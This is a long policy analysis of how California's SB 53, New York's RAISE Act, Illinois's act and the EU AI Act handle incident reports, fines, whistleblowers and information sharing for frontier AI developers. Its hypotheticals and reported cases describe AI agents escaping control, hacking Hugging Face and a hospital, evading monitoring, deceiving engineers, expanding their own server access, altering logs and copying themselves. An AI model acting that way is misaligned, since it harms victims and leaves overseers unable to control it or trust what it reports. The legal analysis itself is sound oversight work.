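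In the EU, the Commission can impose a fine without going to court first. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must let the provider respond to preliminary findings. The provider can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

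These fines are for breaches of the Act rather than the Code of Practice. A signatory that reported a death on the twelfth day would miss the Code's ten-day deadline, but to fine it, the Commission would still have to show that the delay was "undue" under the Act.

### The same hidden incident under each law

Suppose a San Francisco developer with an annual turnover of €30 billion loses control of a released model in March 2027. The model disables the computers of a German hospital, and a patient dies. Engineers trace the death to the model within days, but executives decide not to tell any authority. The model is also on sale in New York, so all three laws require a report.

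| Law | Deadline for the report | Maximum fine for this omission | Time the company takes to earn that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | $1 million | Less than 20 minutes |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation | Less than 20 minutes |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay; 10 days under the Code | €900 million | About 11 days |

If the executives thought they had a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be at most $200,000 in the two states together and €90 million in the EU. California's earlier maximum of $10 million would not have changed the comparison much, because the company earns that in less than three hours.

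An EU fine would probably be well below €900 million. It must be proportionate to the gravity and duration of the breach, and the Commission has no earlier cases under these rules to draw on. In the United States, concealment could expose the company to lawsuits as well as state fines. A lawsuit could force it to hand over internal messages, and the patient's family could seek damages under ordinary liability law.

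### Smaller developers have a duty but face no state fine

California and New York require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but their penalty clauses cover only large developers. If the developer in the example had $400 million in revenue, it would break both laws by not reporting the incident but owe nothing under either penalty clause. The EU could still fine it up to €15 million, because the EU's duties apply to any provider of a model with systemic risk.

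This gap may affect few companies at any one time. In January 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, whose revenue would count toward the threshold. But a new company with wealthy investors could train a very powerful model before it had many customers. The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing company might avoid penalties for months after its revenue passed $500 million.

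SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, so California might still be able to act under its unfair competition law, which lets the attorney general sue over unlawful business practices. The company could reply that the Legislature deliberately spared small developers and that the state should not use a general law to get around that choice.

### False statements and the good-faith exception

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. New York copied both rules. As with missing reports, the penalties apply only to large developers.

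The good-faith exception applies only if the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company's logs show no transfer of its model's weights, so it tells Cal OES that intruders did not copy them, and it later learns that the intruders altered the logs. The exception would probably cover that statement. If the company's security team had already warned that the logs were unreliable, the executives' belief might have been sincere but unreasonable, and the exception would then not apply. The Legislature added the exception in the September 2025 amendments.

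The rules on false statements do not clearly cover every fact in an incident report. A company that files late might give a false date of discovery to hide the delay, and argue that the date is not a statement about catastrophic risk. The attorney general could respond that the date concerns how the company manages that risk, or that a report with a false date does not meet SB 53's reporting requirement.

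Omissions are harder to punish, because a company that says nothing about a subject has arguably not made a statement about it. EU law is stricter when the Commission has formally requested information, because the Commission can fine a company for an "incomplete" reply as well as an incorrect or misleading one. The Act has no separate good-faith exception, but the need to show intent or negligence should protect a company that took care and still made an honest mistake.

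That EU rule applies to replies to formal requests, not to documents that companies send without one. If a signatory left a damaging test result out of its Model Report, the Commission would have to show that the signatory had breached another duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission could also formally request the result and fine the company if it gave a false answer.

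### What each authority can demand

SB 53 does not give Cal OES the power to make a company answer questions, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the office also lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments subpoena documents and witnesses on matters within their jurisdiction. Cal OES is part of the Governor's office, and nobody appears to have tested whether its director could use this power to check a report under SB 53.

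In New York, each large developer must name contacts to receive the office's inquiries, but the act does not expressly require a reply. The superintendent of financial services, who heads the department, has general subpoena powers that the office might be able to use. The office could also require more information by regulation.

| Authority | Can it demand records? | Can it test a model? | Can it restrict a model? |
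|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | SB 53 gives it no such power | No | No |
| California attorney general | Yes, by subpoena under general law | Perhaps, by seeking access through a lawsuit | Only by persuading a court |
| New York office | Perhaps, under the department's general powers | The act gives it no such power | The act gives it no such power |
| New York attorney general | Yes, by subpoena under general law | Perhaps, by seeking access through a lawsuit | Only by persuading a court |
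| AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the Act, the office can request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and request access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 then allows the office to request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses any of these requests can face the same 3% fine.

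After the hospital death, the AI Office could therefore demand the model's logs, test whether the model could attack another hospital, and have it taken off the EU market. Tests would not show what executives knew in March, so the office would also need internal messages. The Act's articles on general-purpose models do not appear to provide for surprise inspections like those the Commission conducts in cartel cases, so the office would have to ask for the messages and rely on the threat of a fine.

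California's dispute with OpenAI gives some idea of how well subpoenas work. Attorney General Rob Bonta served one on the company in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI responded with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

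According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Under the interpretation Cal OES applied to the Hugging Face breach, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of these events. The attorney general could still ask about them because his subpoena powers do not depend on the definition of a critical safety incident.

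### How a hidden incident might surface

Victims and outside researchers can expose an attack on another organization. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of its agents' escape only from Hugging Face, so a missing report may mean that the developer doesn't know what its models have done. A developer does not violate California's reporting duty by failing to report an incident it doesn't know about. But if it missed the incident because it neglected monitoring promised in its framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty for that neglect.

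If a model deceives only its own developer, the company's staff may be the only people who know. Their protection for reporting it depends on their job and on which authority they tell.

#### California's covered employees

SB 53 bars frontier developers of any size from silencing or retaliating against "covered employees," who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies when they report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They need only "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, so they are still protected if it turns out to be wrong.

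It is unclear how many people this covers. The Institute for Law & AI's broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because stolen weights can lead to a critical safety incident. A narrow reading would include only a company's safety team, or even just the members who work on catastrophic risks.

The definition matters less for a missing report, because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a government agency. Failing to report a critical safety incident violates SB 53, so in the hospital example, a software engineer with no safety duties could tell the attorney general and be protected.

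She would first need reasonable cause to believe that the company had not reported the death, which could be hard to establish because the reports are confidential. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they file a report, since employees might otherwise contact the attorney general unnecessarily.

The distinction between covered employees and other workers matters when nobody has broken the law. Suppose an engineer sees a model repeatedly evade monitoring and fears that it could cause a catastrophe, but the company has no duty to report this. SB 53 protects her if she is a covered employee. If she isn't, the general law may not protect her, because it covers reports of legal violations rather than reports of danger alone.

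SB 53 also does not protect contractors, whom the Legislature removed from the bill in September 2025. AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for dangerous behavior, so some of the people best placed to notice a hidden incident are unprotected. Contractors who work full-time for one company under a long contract might persuade a court that they are employees.

Covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline must keep callers' identities confidential during the initial review. SB 53 does not expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency.

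Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who raised a concern monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. These rules leave a written record that the attorney general could subpoena, and they make it harder for directors to claim that nobody told them. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that companies may be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid them to try.

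An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask the court for a temporary order, such as one reinstating her. Once she shows that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the employee's own lawsuit is a greater risk to a large company.

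#### The attorney general's annual report

From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the reports from covered employees it has reviewed. The rules on recipients, online posting and sensitive information are the same as for the Cal OES report on incidents, except that the attorney general must also protect employees' confidentiality.

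Readers could compare the Cal OES report with the attorney general's. If Cal OES listed no incidents for a year in which several employees had accused their companies of hiding some, legislators would have good reason to ask questions. A low number in the attorney general's report would be harder to interpret, because SB 53 does not require the attorney general to review employees' reports, and the annual report need not cover complaints made inside companies, to federal authorities or by employees who are not "covered".

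#### New York and the EU

The RAISE Act contains no employee protections and requires no report on what employees disclose. New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, partly makes up for this. It covers current employees, former employees and individual contractors, and it protects reports of legal violations and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a danger to one person can be enough, whereas SB 53 protects warnings about a danger only if it is on the scale of a catastrophic risk.

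A contractor who tests models in New York may therefore have better protection than one in San Francisco. The New York contractor must usually make a good-faith effort to notify the company before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger or likely destruction of evidence. Employees and contractors can also report incidents through the New York office's public portal, but officials don't have to review those reports, as is also true in California.

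The AI Office opened an online whistleblower channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider can use it to report in any official EU language, and can stay anonymous while they keep corresponding with officials. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

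These protections may do little for people who work outside Europe, which is where most of the leading developers do their research. An engineer in San Francisco could use the AI Office's channel, but might struggle to enforce the directive against an American employer. California law might not help her either, because SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the authorities to which covered employees can report, and the state's general law protects reports of violations of American rather than European law. She would be safer if she also reported to the California attorney general.

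### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have penalized a developer for a missing, late or false confidential report under any of the three laws. New York cannot do so until its act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Bonta took a different legal route over the Hugging Face breach, suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). He accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about how closely it controlled them. *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) also reported the claim about deceptive safety assurances. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

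On its first page, the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53's penalty section. Under those laws, the state can seek court orders as well as money, and does not have to prove that the breach was a critical safety incident. They may also expose OpenAI to larger penalties. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count a misleading claim as a separate violation for each person it reached. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

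In the clearest public accusation of a breach of SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including ones on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, the attorney general could seek a penalty for the missing documents or for OpenAI's failure to follow its framework. The group could find this gap by looking for public documents, but it could not have noticed a missing summary to Cal OES that way.

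The Commission has not yet fined anyone under its new powers. Stanciuc reported that it is preparing formal investigations into agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other companies, and that the investigations could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. OpenAI could object that the breach happened in July, before the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models. The Commission could answer that the duties had applied since August 2025. It would have a stronger case against any failure that continued after 2 August 2026, such as an incident that a company still had not reported, or against an incomplete reply to its requests for information.

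## Federal substitutes and the sharing of reports between governments

California and New York both let a developer replace its state incident reports with reports under a federal rule, once the state has approved that rule. Neither state appears to have approved one yet. If both did, New York's office would still receive a copy of every report, but Cal OES might receive none. Other governments could pass the information on to Cal OES, but SB 53 does not require them to.

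### How a federal rule can replace a state report

OpenAI made a similar proposal to Governor Newsom while SB 53 was before the legislature. R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* describes it as a plan in which developers would follow national and global guidelines and states would treat federal standards as the baseline for compliance. The California Legislature adopted a narrower version that covers only federal documents. A company therefore cannot meet California's requirements by following the EU's Code of Practice, even though the Code's deadlines for a first report are as short as California's or shorter.

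The substitution works in five steps:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
2. A developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to comply by following the federal document.
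3. The state then treats the developer as complying with SB 53's reporting section, to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates SB 53.
5. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the document stops meeting the conditions. The developer can withdraw its declaration at any time.

New York's steps are the same. In both states, a developer's declaration can turn voluntary federal guidance into a legal duty. Suppose a federal agency publishes guidance that recommends reporting incidents within 72 hours, Cal OES designates that guidance, and a developer declares that it will follow it. If the developer then reports an incident on the sixth day, it has violated SB 53, even though California's own deadline is 15 days.

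The attorney general could probably seek a fine for that late report, because SB 53 penalizes a failure to report an incident as its reporting section requires. It is less clear whether a fine would be available if the guidance also recommended an analysis of the cause within 60 days and the developer never wrote one. The omission would violate the act, but the developer could argue that it is not one of the four kinds of conduct the act penalizes.

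Neither state defines "substantially equivalent". Officials would have to compare the kinds of incident covered, the deadlines and the contents of the reports, and a federal rule might be stricter on one and weaker on another. The two states could also disagree. A federal rule with a 15-day deadline would match California's, but New York allows only three days.

### Why California could lose sight of incidents

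Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer that uses a federal substitute must send each incident report to federal authorities and a copy to the state at the same time, so New York's office would still know about every incident and could include it in the annual report. The copies should also be exempt from the Freedom of Information Law, because the developer submits them under the same section as ordinary incident reports.

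SB 53 has no such requirement, and states that a federal document can qualify even if it does not require any reporting to California. If every major developer switched to a federal substitute, the annual report could be empty even in a year with several serious incidents, because it covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. Cal OES would still know which companies had switched, because they must declare it, and could say so in the report.

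SB 53 allows but does not require the office to designate federal documents, so the office can avoid this problem by designating only those under which California would get copies. A developer might object that the Legislature expressly decided that copies were unnecessary, but that provision only makes a document eligible, and the office can still decline to designate it.

Cal OES could also ask New York for its copies, which New York's office may share with other governmental entities. But SB 53's exemption from the Public Records Act covers reports submitted to Cal OES under SB 53, and it might not cover a copy from New York. Cal OES would then need another legal ground to withhold the copy. The California Legislature could solve both problems by adopting New York's rule on copies.

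Illinois, the third state to pass a law of this kind, lets federal rules replace much more. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026, and the Daily Herald reported that it was modeled on similar bills in California and New York. The act defines a critical safety incident the same way as the other two states' laws. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires.

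| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state have to designate a federal document? | No | No | Yes, if one qualifies |
| What can the federal document replace? | The reporting section | Incident reports and urgent warnings | The whole act |
| Must it require independent audits? | No | No | Yes |
| Must developers send the state copies of their federal reports? | No | Yes | No |

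The audit condition makes it harder for a federal document to qualify in Illinois. But if one did qualify, state law might no longer require a developer that followed it to send incident reports to the state or publish a safety framework.

Illinois is also less clear about how the arrangement ends. If a federal document stops qualifying, the agency must update the guidance on its website. But the act describes the developer's protection as lasting until the developer withdraws, and does not mention the agency ending it. A developer could argue that it may keep relying on a federal rule after Congress weakens it. The agency could reply that the protection applies only to designated documents, so it ends when the designation does.

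### Whether a substitute also replaces internal-use summaries

In California, a developer that follows a designated federal document almost certainly must still send Cal OES summaries of risks from internal use. Following the document counts as complying with "this section" of SB 53, meaning section 22757.13, which covers incident reports. The duty to send the summaries is in section 22757.12.

The test for designating a federal document concerns only incident reporting, so it would be strange if a document that did not mention internal use could replace the summaries. A company could point out that section 22757.13 also mentions the summaries, but that passage only requires Cal OES to set up a way of receiving them and to protect them.

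This could leave Cal OES with incomplete information. For example, a developer might warn the office in its April summary that a model could evade monitoring, but report only to a federal agency when the model did so in June and deceived the company's engineers.

New York avoids any doubt by limiting the substitution to the subdivision on incident reports. In Illinois, a federal document can replace the whole act, including the duty to provide summaries of internal use. That duty could lapse, because none of the conditions for designation expressly requires the federal document to provide for regular summaries. Illinois could argue that a developer complies only "to the extent" that it meets an equivalent federal standard, so a duty with no federal counterpart would survive. A developer would read the same words as protecting it as long as it did everything the federal document required.

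### Whether any existing federal document would qualify

California would have to adopt a regulation to make a designation, and agencies normally have to announce regulations in advance, so a designation would be hard to miss. New York's act is not yet in force.

The best candidate for a federal substitute is the October 2026 guidance on "control incidents", in which an agent compromises its operator's controls by taking actions nobody instructed. The guidance would cover many losses of control that the state laws leave out. But it would not cover a terrorist releasing a pathogen by following a model's instructions, because the model would have done what it was told. It also would not cover a theft of model weights by human hackers that led to someone's death. Both events could be critical safety incidents under the state laws, so the guidance is probably not an adequate substitute by itself.

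Other federal arrangements concern testing rather than incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, describes a voluntary scheme from June 2026 in which companies give the federal government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Federal officials may learn a great deal about a model's abilities through these arrangements, but testing before release does not replace reports of incidents afterwards.

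The White House's SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An audit requirement could help meet Illinois's extra condition, but Illinois would still need a federal standard for reporting incidents.

The older Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is also a poor substitute. It provides for reports to the federal government within 72 hours, but it is meant for companies that suffer cyberattacks. A developer whose own model deceived it would not obviously have anything to report.

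### Federal contracts and preemption

SB 53 also has two federal exceptions that do not depend on Cal OES. The act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, or that federal law preempts (overrides) it.

The contract clause could matter for military work. Suppose a developer runs a model for the Department of Defense under a contract that forbids it to tell anyone else about the project, and the model deceives the developer's engineers. SB 53 would require the developer to report this to Cal OES, but the contract takes precedence if the developer cannot comply with both the contract and the law.

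The word "strictly" should limit this exception. SB 53 requires so little detail that a developer could often report an incident without revealing anything the contract protects, so there would be no strict conflict. But the developer first decides whether a conflict exists, and Cal OES would struggle to check that decision because it might not know about the contract. A federal agency could also keep incidents from the state by writing broad secrecy terms into its contracts. The RAISE Act has no equivalent exception, though a developer could still argue in court that federal law overrides New York's reporting duty.

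President Trump's administration has tried to weaken state AI laws more generally. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws", as CSIS explains. The order cannot cancel SB 53 or the RAISE Act by itself. The task force would have to persuade a court that an act conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. No court appears to have suspended either state's reporting duties. Loss of funding could still pressure a state legislature that was considering stricter reporting duties.

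In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state AI laws. If Congress overrode the states' incident reporting rules, this would go further than the states' own substitution clauses, because New York would lose even its right to copies.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has become less willing to override the states. In 2025 it considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A June 2026 bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

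In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would set uniform national standards for incident reporting, audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) counted 11 AI bills that had cleared committee by mid-September, including one with incident-reporting requirements, but none had reached the House floor.

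By December, the three major proposals were Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

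If one of these bills became law with a duty to report incidents, the states' substitution clauses would matter for the first time, because Cal OES and New York's office would have a binding federal standard to compare with their own. Developers would probably press both offices to designate that standard so that they could write one report instead of several.

Protecting only "stronger" state laws could also cause disputes over which laws qualify. Suppose Congress required reports within 72 hours, but only for incidents that killed someone. California's deadline is later, but its law covers more kinds of incidents. A developer might claim that federal law had replaced California's reporting duty, while the state might reply that its law was stronger because it covered more incidents. Congress could prevent this dispute by stating that states may keep their own reporting requirements.

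The bills have very little time left because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Members will have to reintroduce any that have not passed by then.

### Sharing within the United States

Illinois can collect a warning and then struggle to pass it on. Its emergency management agency and attorney general may send incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. As in California, the list of documents they may send omits the internal-use summaries. The Illinois General Assembly also limits access to the summaries to people with a specific need to know.

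Suppose an official in Springfield reads in a summary that an unreleased model has learned to copy itself onto other companies' servers. She can show the summary to attorney general's staff who need to know, because the access rule names both that office and her own agency. It is much less clear whether she can send it to CAISI, even though CAISI has people who could test the claim. Like Cal OES, she would be unsure whether the act forbids sharing summaries or just doesn't mention it.

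Arnold and Llerena object that this information is less useful when it is "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". The restriction is avoidable, since New York's office can share both incident reports and summaries.

States also differ in whether they can share reports with one another. If New York learned of an incident well before California's longer deadline, it could forward the report to Cal OES. It is unclear whether Illinois could do the same, because Illinois, like California, does not list other states among the recipients of its reports.

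No state appears to have published an agreement with another state or a federal agency on exchanging frontier AI reports. Narayan proposes using the existing platform for financial regulators, which would provide the technology, but California and Illinois might still need new legal authority to send anything through it. CAISI's testing agreements are with companies, so they do not provide for sharing between governments.

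The state acts do not require federal agencies to send information back to the states. If California designated a federal substitute, Cal OES would depend on federal agencies to tell it about incidents voluntarily, which is risky because the administration opposes state AI laws. Federal officials might also classify a report about a model's ability to design weapons, and few California officials could then read it.

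### From the EU to other countries

Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary, it must respect relevant international and trade agreements, and the two sides must already have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

Sharing reports could be useful to the United States because the AI Office can obtain much more detail than American states can. If a developer filed a thorough incident report with the AI Office and a four-item report with California, the European report might help American officials find the cause. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States and its close allies share selected information about AI security incidents. They accept that such a system would be costly to set up, but argue that it would improve security with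 little extra regulation.

No arrangement under Article 78(5) that covers frontier AI reports appears to be public, but regulators in other fields have made similar ones. The US Food and Drug Administration and European regulators, for example, exchange confidential information, including trade secrets, about inspections of medicine factories. An AI agreement could likewise specify which officials may read a report, whether they may pass it on, and what happens if someone requests it under the US Freedom of Information Act.

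The main difficulty may be finding the right partner. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, whose research on model capabilities Arnold and Llerena value, test models but do not regulate companies. The Commission might have to decide whether either is a "regulatory authority". A regulator in the Commerce Department, as the bills in Congress propose, would fit the article more easily. Cal OES and New York's office have a better claim to be regulators than CAISI or the Institute, but they belong to state governments, and the article refers to authorities "of third countries".

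National security concerns could also limit sharing between governments. In June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that barred people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Officials who object to foreign access to a model might also object to a foreign government sharing detailed descriptions of it. Information about an incident's victims and the fix they need should be easier to share than information about how the model works.

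Until there is an agreement, the AI Office can ask a developer to send its report directly to an American agency. This avoids Article 78 because a developer can generally share its own secrets with anyone, but it works only if the developer cooperates.

### The case for sharing, and what could go wrong

Arnold and Llerena compare sharing reports to earning a return on an investment. A company has already done most of the work once it has investigated an incident and written a report, but society benefits little if the report stays with an office that cannot act on it. They give the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The federal government led the response because the concern was national security, and an emergency management agency in Illinois could hardly have coordinated it.

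Sharing would also help officials spot weaknesses common to several companies, since each agency may hold a report on only one of them.

However, every additional copy increases the risk of a leak, and Arnold and Llerena agree that companies need clear rules on confidentiality. Governments could reduce the risk by sharing less of each document. A federal cybersecurity agency may need the technical details of an attack, while another state's regulator may need only the date, the type of model and a warning to watch for similar behavior.

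Companies also worry that a report will reach prosecutors. In Illinois it goes directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue under the act. New York's office must consider forwarding reports to the state's attorney general. None of the three state acts prevents an attorney general from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it. A developer's lawyers may therefore keep the report as short as the law allows, which would leave little worth sharing with other governments.

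The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 generally bars governments from bringing enforcement actions based on information obtained solely from a company's report, and it keeps the report itself out of evidence in court. States could adopt the same rule for frontier AI reports without protecting the underlying facts, since an attorney general could still subpoena the company's logs and internal messages.

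That protection would make enforcement harder, because a report is sometimes the first sign that a company has broken the law. If an incident report revealed that a developer had ignored its own safety framework, the attorney general would have to prove the violation from other evidence. The rule would suit near misses best, because officials want companies to describe them candidly and there is usually no victim to compensate, but it is harder to defend for an incident in which people have died.

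## How much the public learns, and whether regulators should publish more

None of the three laws requires officials to publish a developer's confidential report, even after a delay or without the company's name. California officials must post a yearly summary of critical safety incidents online. New York officials must write one but don't have to publish it, and EU officials don't have to write one.

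### What each authority must pass on

| What is filed | Who reads it | Where it may go | What officials must report onward | To whom, and from when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: incident reports | Cal OES | The state's Legislature, Governor and agencies; the federal government | Anonymized, aggregated information on reviewed incidents | Legislature and Governor, with a copy online; yearly from 1 January 2027 |
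| California: internal-use summaries | Cal OES staff with a specific need to know | Unclear | Nothing | No one |
| California: reports from covered employees | The attorney general | Same as incident reports | Anonymized, aggregated information on reviewed reports | Legislature and Governor, with a copy online; yearly from 1 January 2027 |
| New York: incident reports | The New York office | Other governmental entities | Anonymized, aggregated information on reviewed incidents | The governor and eight legislators; yearly from 1 January 2028 |
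| New York: internal-use summaries | Authorized staff of the New York office | Other governmental entities | Nothing specific, though the annual report may discuss them | No one |
| EU: safety frameworks and Model Reports | The AI Office | Other EU authorities; foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement | Nothing about their contents | No one |
| EU: serious incident reports | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Other EU authorities; foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement | Nothing | No one |
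| EU: qualified alerts from the scientific panel | The AI Office | Not specified | Any measures the office plans to take | The AI Board, before the office acts |

The EU's AI Office receives the most detail, including unredacted test results, but has the least duty to inform the public. Only California's officials must post anything online about what developers tell them in confidence, and Cal OES may receive just a few paragraphs about an incident.

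Even Californians may get little to read. *Government Code section 9795* requires every agency report to the California Legislature to come with a summary of at most one page. In a year with one or two incidents, the full report might also fit on one page.

### Why anonymity is hard with so few companies

The public will not learn from California's report which models pose a threat, because the information in it must be anonymized (CalMatters, 2025). But readers may be able to work out which models they are.

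Suppose New York's public register lists six large frontier developers: Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, Elm and Fir. In 2028 Cal OES reviews two critical safety incidents. In one, a coding model at Alder hid from engineers that it had expanded its own access to the company's servers. Alder described the incident on its website in April. In the other, a model that Fir's scientists were using for biological research altered its activity logs. Fir reported this incident only to Cal OES.

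Cal OES names no companies in its January 2029 report, but it mentions that one incident involved coding and the other biological research. A reader recognizes the coding incident as Alder's. If the other five companies are equally likely to have had the second incident, each has a 20% chance. Only Cedar and Fir have described using their models for biology, which raises the chance for each of them to 50%. Then the reader finds that Fir added protections for activity logs to its safety framework in August, a change it had to publish. The reader can now reasonably guess that the second company was Fir, although nobody has leaked anything.

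Cal OES could publish only the number of incidents, without their subject matter. A journalist would still know that one of the two was Alder's, and could ask the other five companies whether they had filed a report. Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm have good reason to answer no. Fir could refuse to comment, but once the others had answered, its refusal would reveal that it had filed the other report. Fir could not safely lie, because SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

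The office might therefore decide to withhold the number too. Statistical agencies often withhold small figures. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention hides counts of one to nine deaths in its public database so that nobody can identify the people who died. If Cal OES followed the same rule, it would report "fewer than ten" incidents. If incidents averaged two a year, it could report the same thing every January, and readers could not tell whether the number was rising or falling.

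Combining several years would help a little, but at that rate the total would take five years to reach ten. Combining California's figures with New York's would hardly help, because the same companies would mostly report the same incidents to both states.

A broader definition of a reportable incident would help more, because the current narrow one leaves incidents out and makes it harder to keep companies anonymous. If several companies had to report losses of control like the 80 or more that OpenAI has admitted, Cal OES could publish figures on how often monitoring had failed, or how long models had gone undetected, without identifying any company.

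SB 53 does not define "anonymized", so Cal OES has some choice about how cautious to be. It could read the word as requiring only that it remove names, even if a determined reader might guess them. It could also ask a company such as Alder for permission to discuss an incident the company has already made public, though each incident it links to a company makes it easier to guess which companies were behind the others.

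### What a report of zero incidents would mean

If the first annual report lists no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether 2026 was a safe year. The breach of Hugging Face, which is already publicly known, would be missing because Cal OES put it below the threshold. Senator Scott Wiener considers this gap in the law a mistake, according to Pho. The report could also list no incidents because developers misjudged an incident, concealed it or never noticed it, or because Cal OES had not finished its review.

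Even if companies report everything they should, one annual report with no critical safety incidents is weak evidence that the underlying danger is low, and it would take several in a row to show much. If incidents happen independently at an average rate of one a year across the industry, about 37% of years would have none. At an average of three a year, about 5% still would.

A count of zero incidents would tell the public more if Cal OES also published how many reports it received from developers and from the public, how many it judged to fall below the threshold, and how many companies sent internal-use summaries. If it had received no reports, the zero would suggest that companies saw nothing they had to report, whereas 30 rejected reports would suggest that the threshold was high. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to publish these figures, but it does not appear to forbid it.

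### The case for secrecy

Publishing reports could leave both officials and the public knowing less, because companies might report fewer incidents. A company has to judge for itself whether a model's deception was serious enough to report. It has less reason to withhold a doubtful case if it expects the report to stay private, but if it expects headlines, its lawyers will look for reasons why the incident does not qualify. California's maximum fine of $1 million would do little to prevent this, because a story about a model that deceived its makers could cost the company far more in lost customers and investment.

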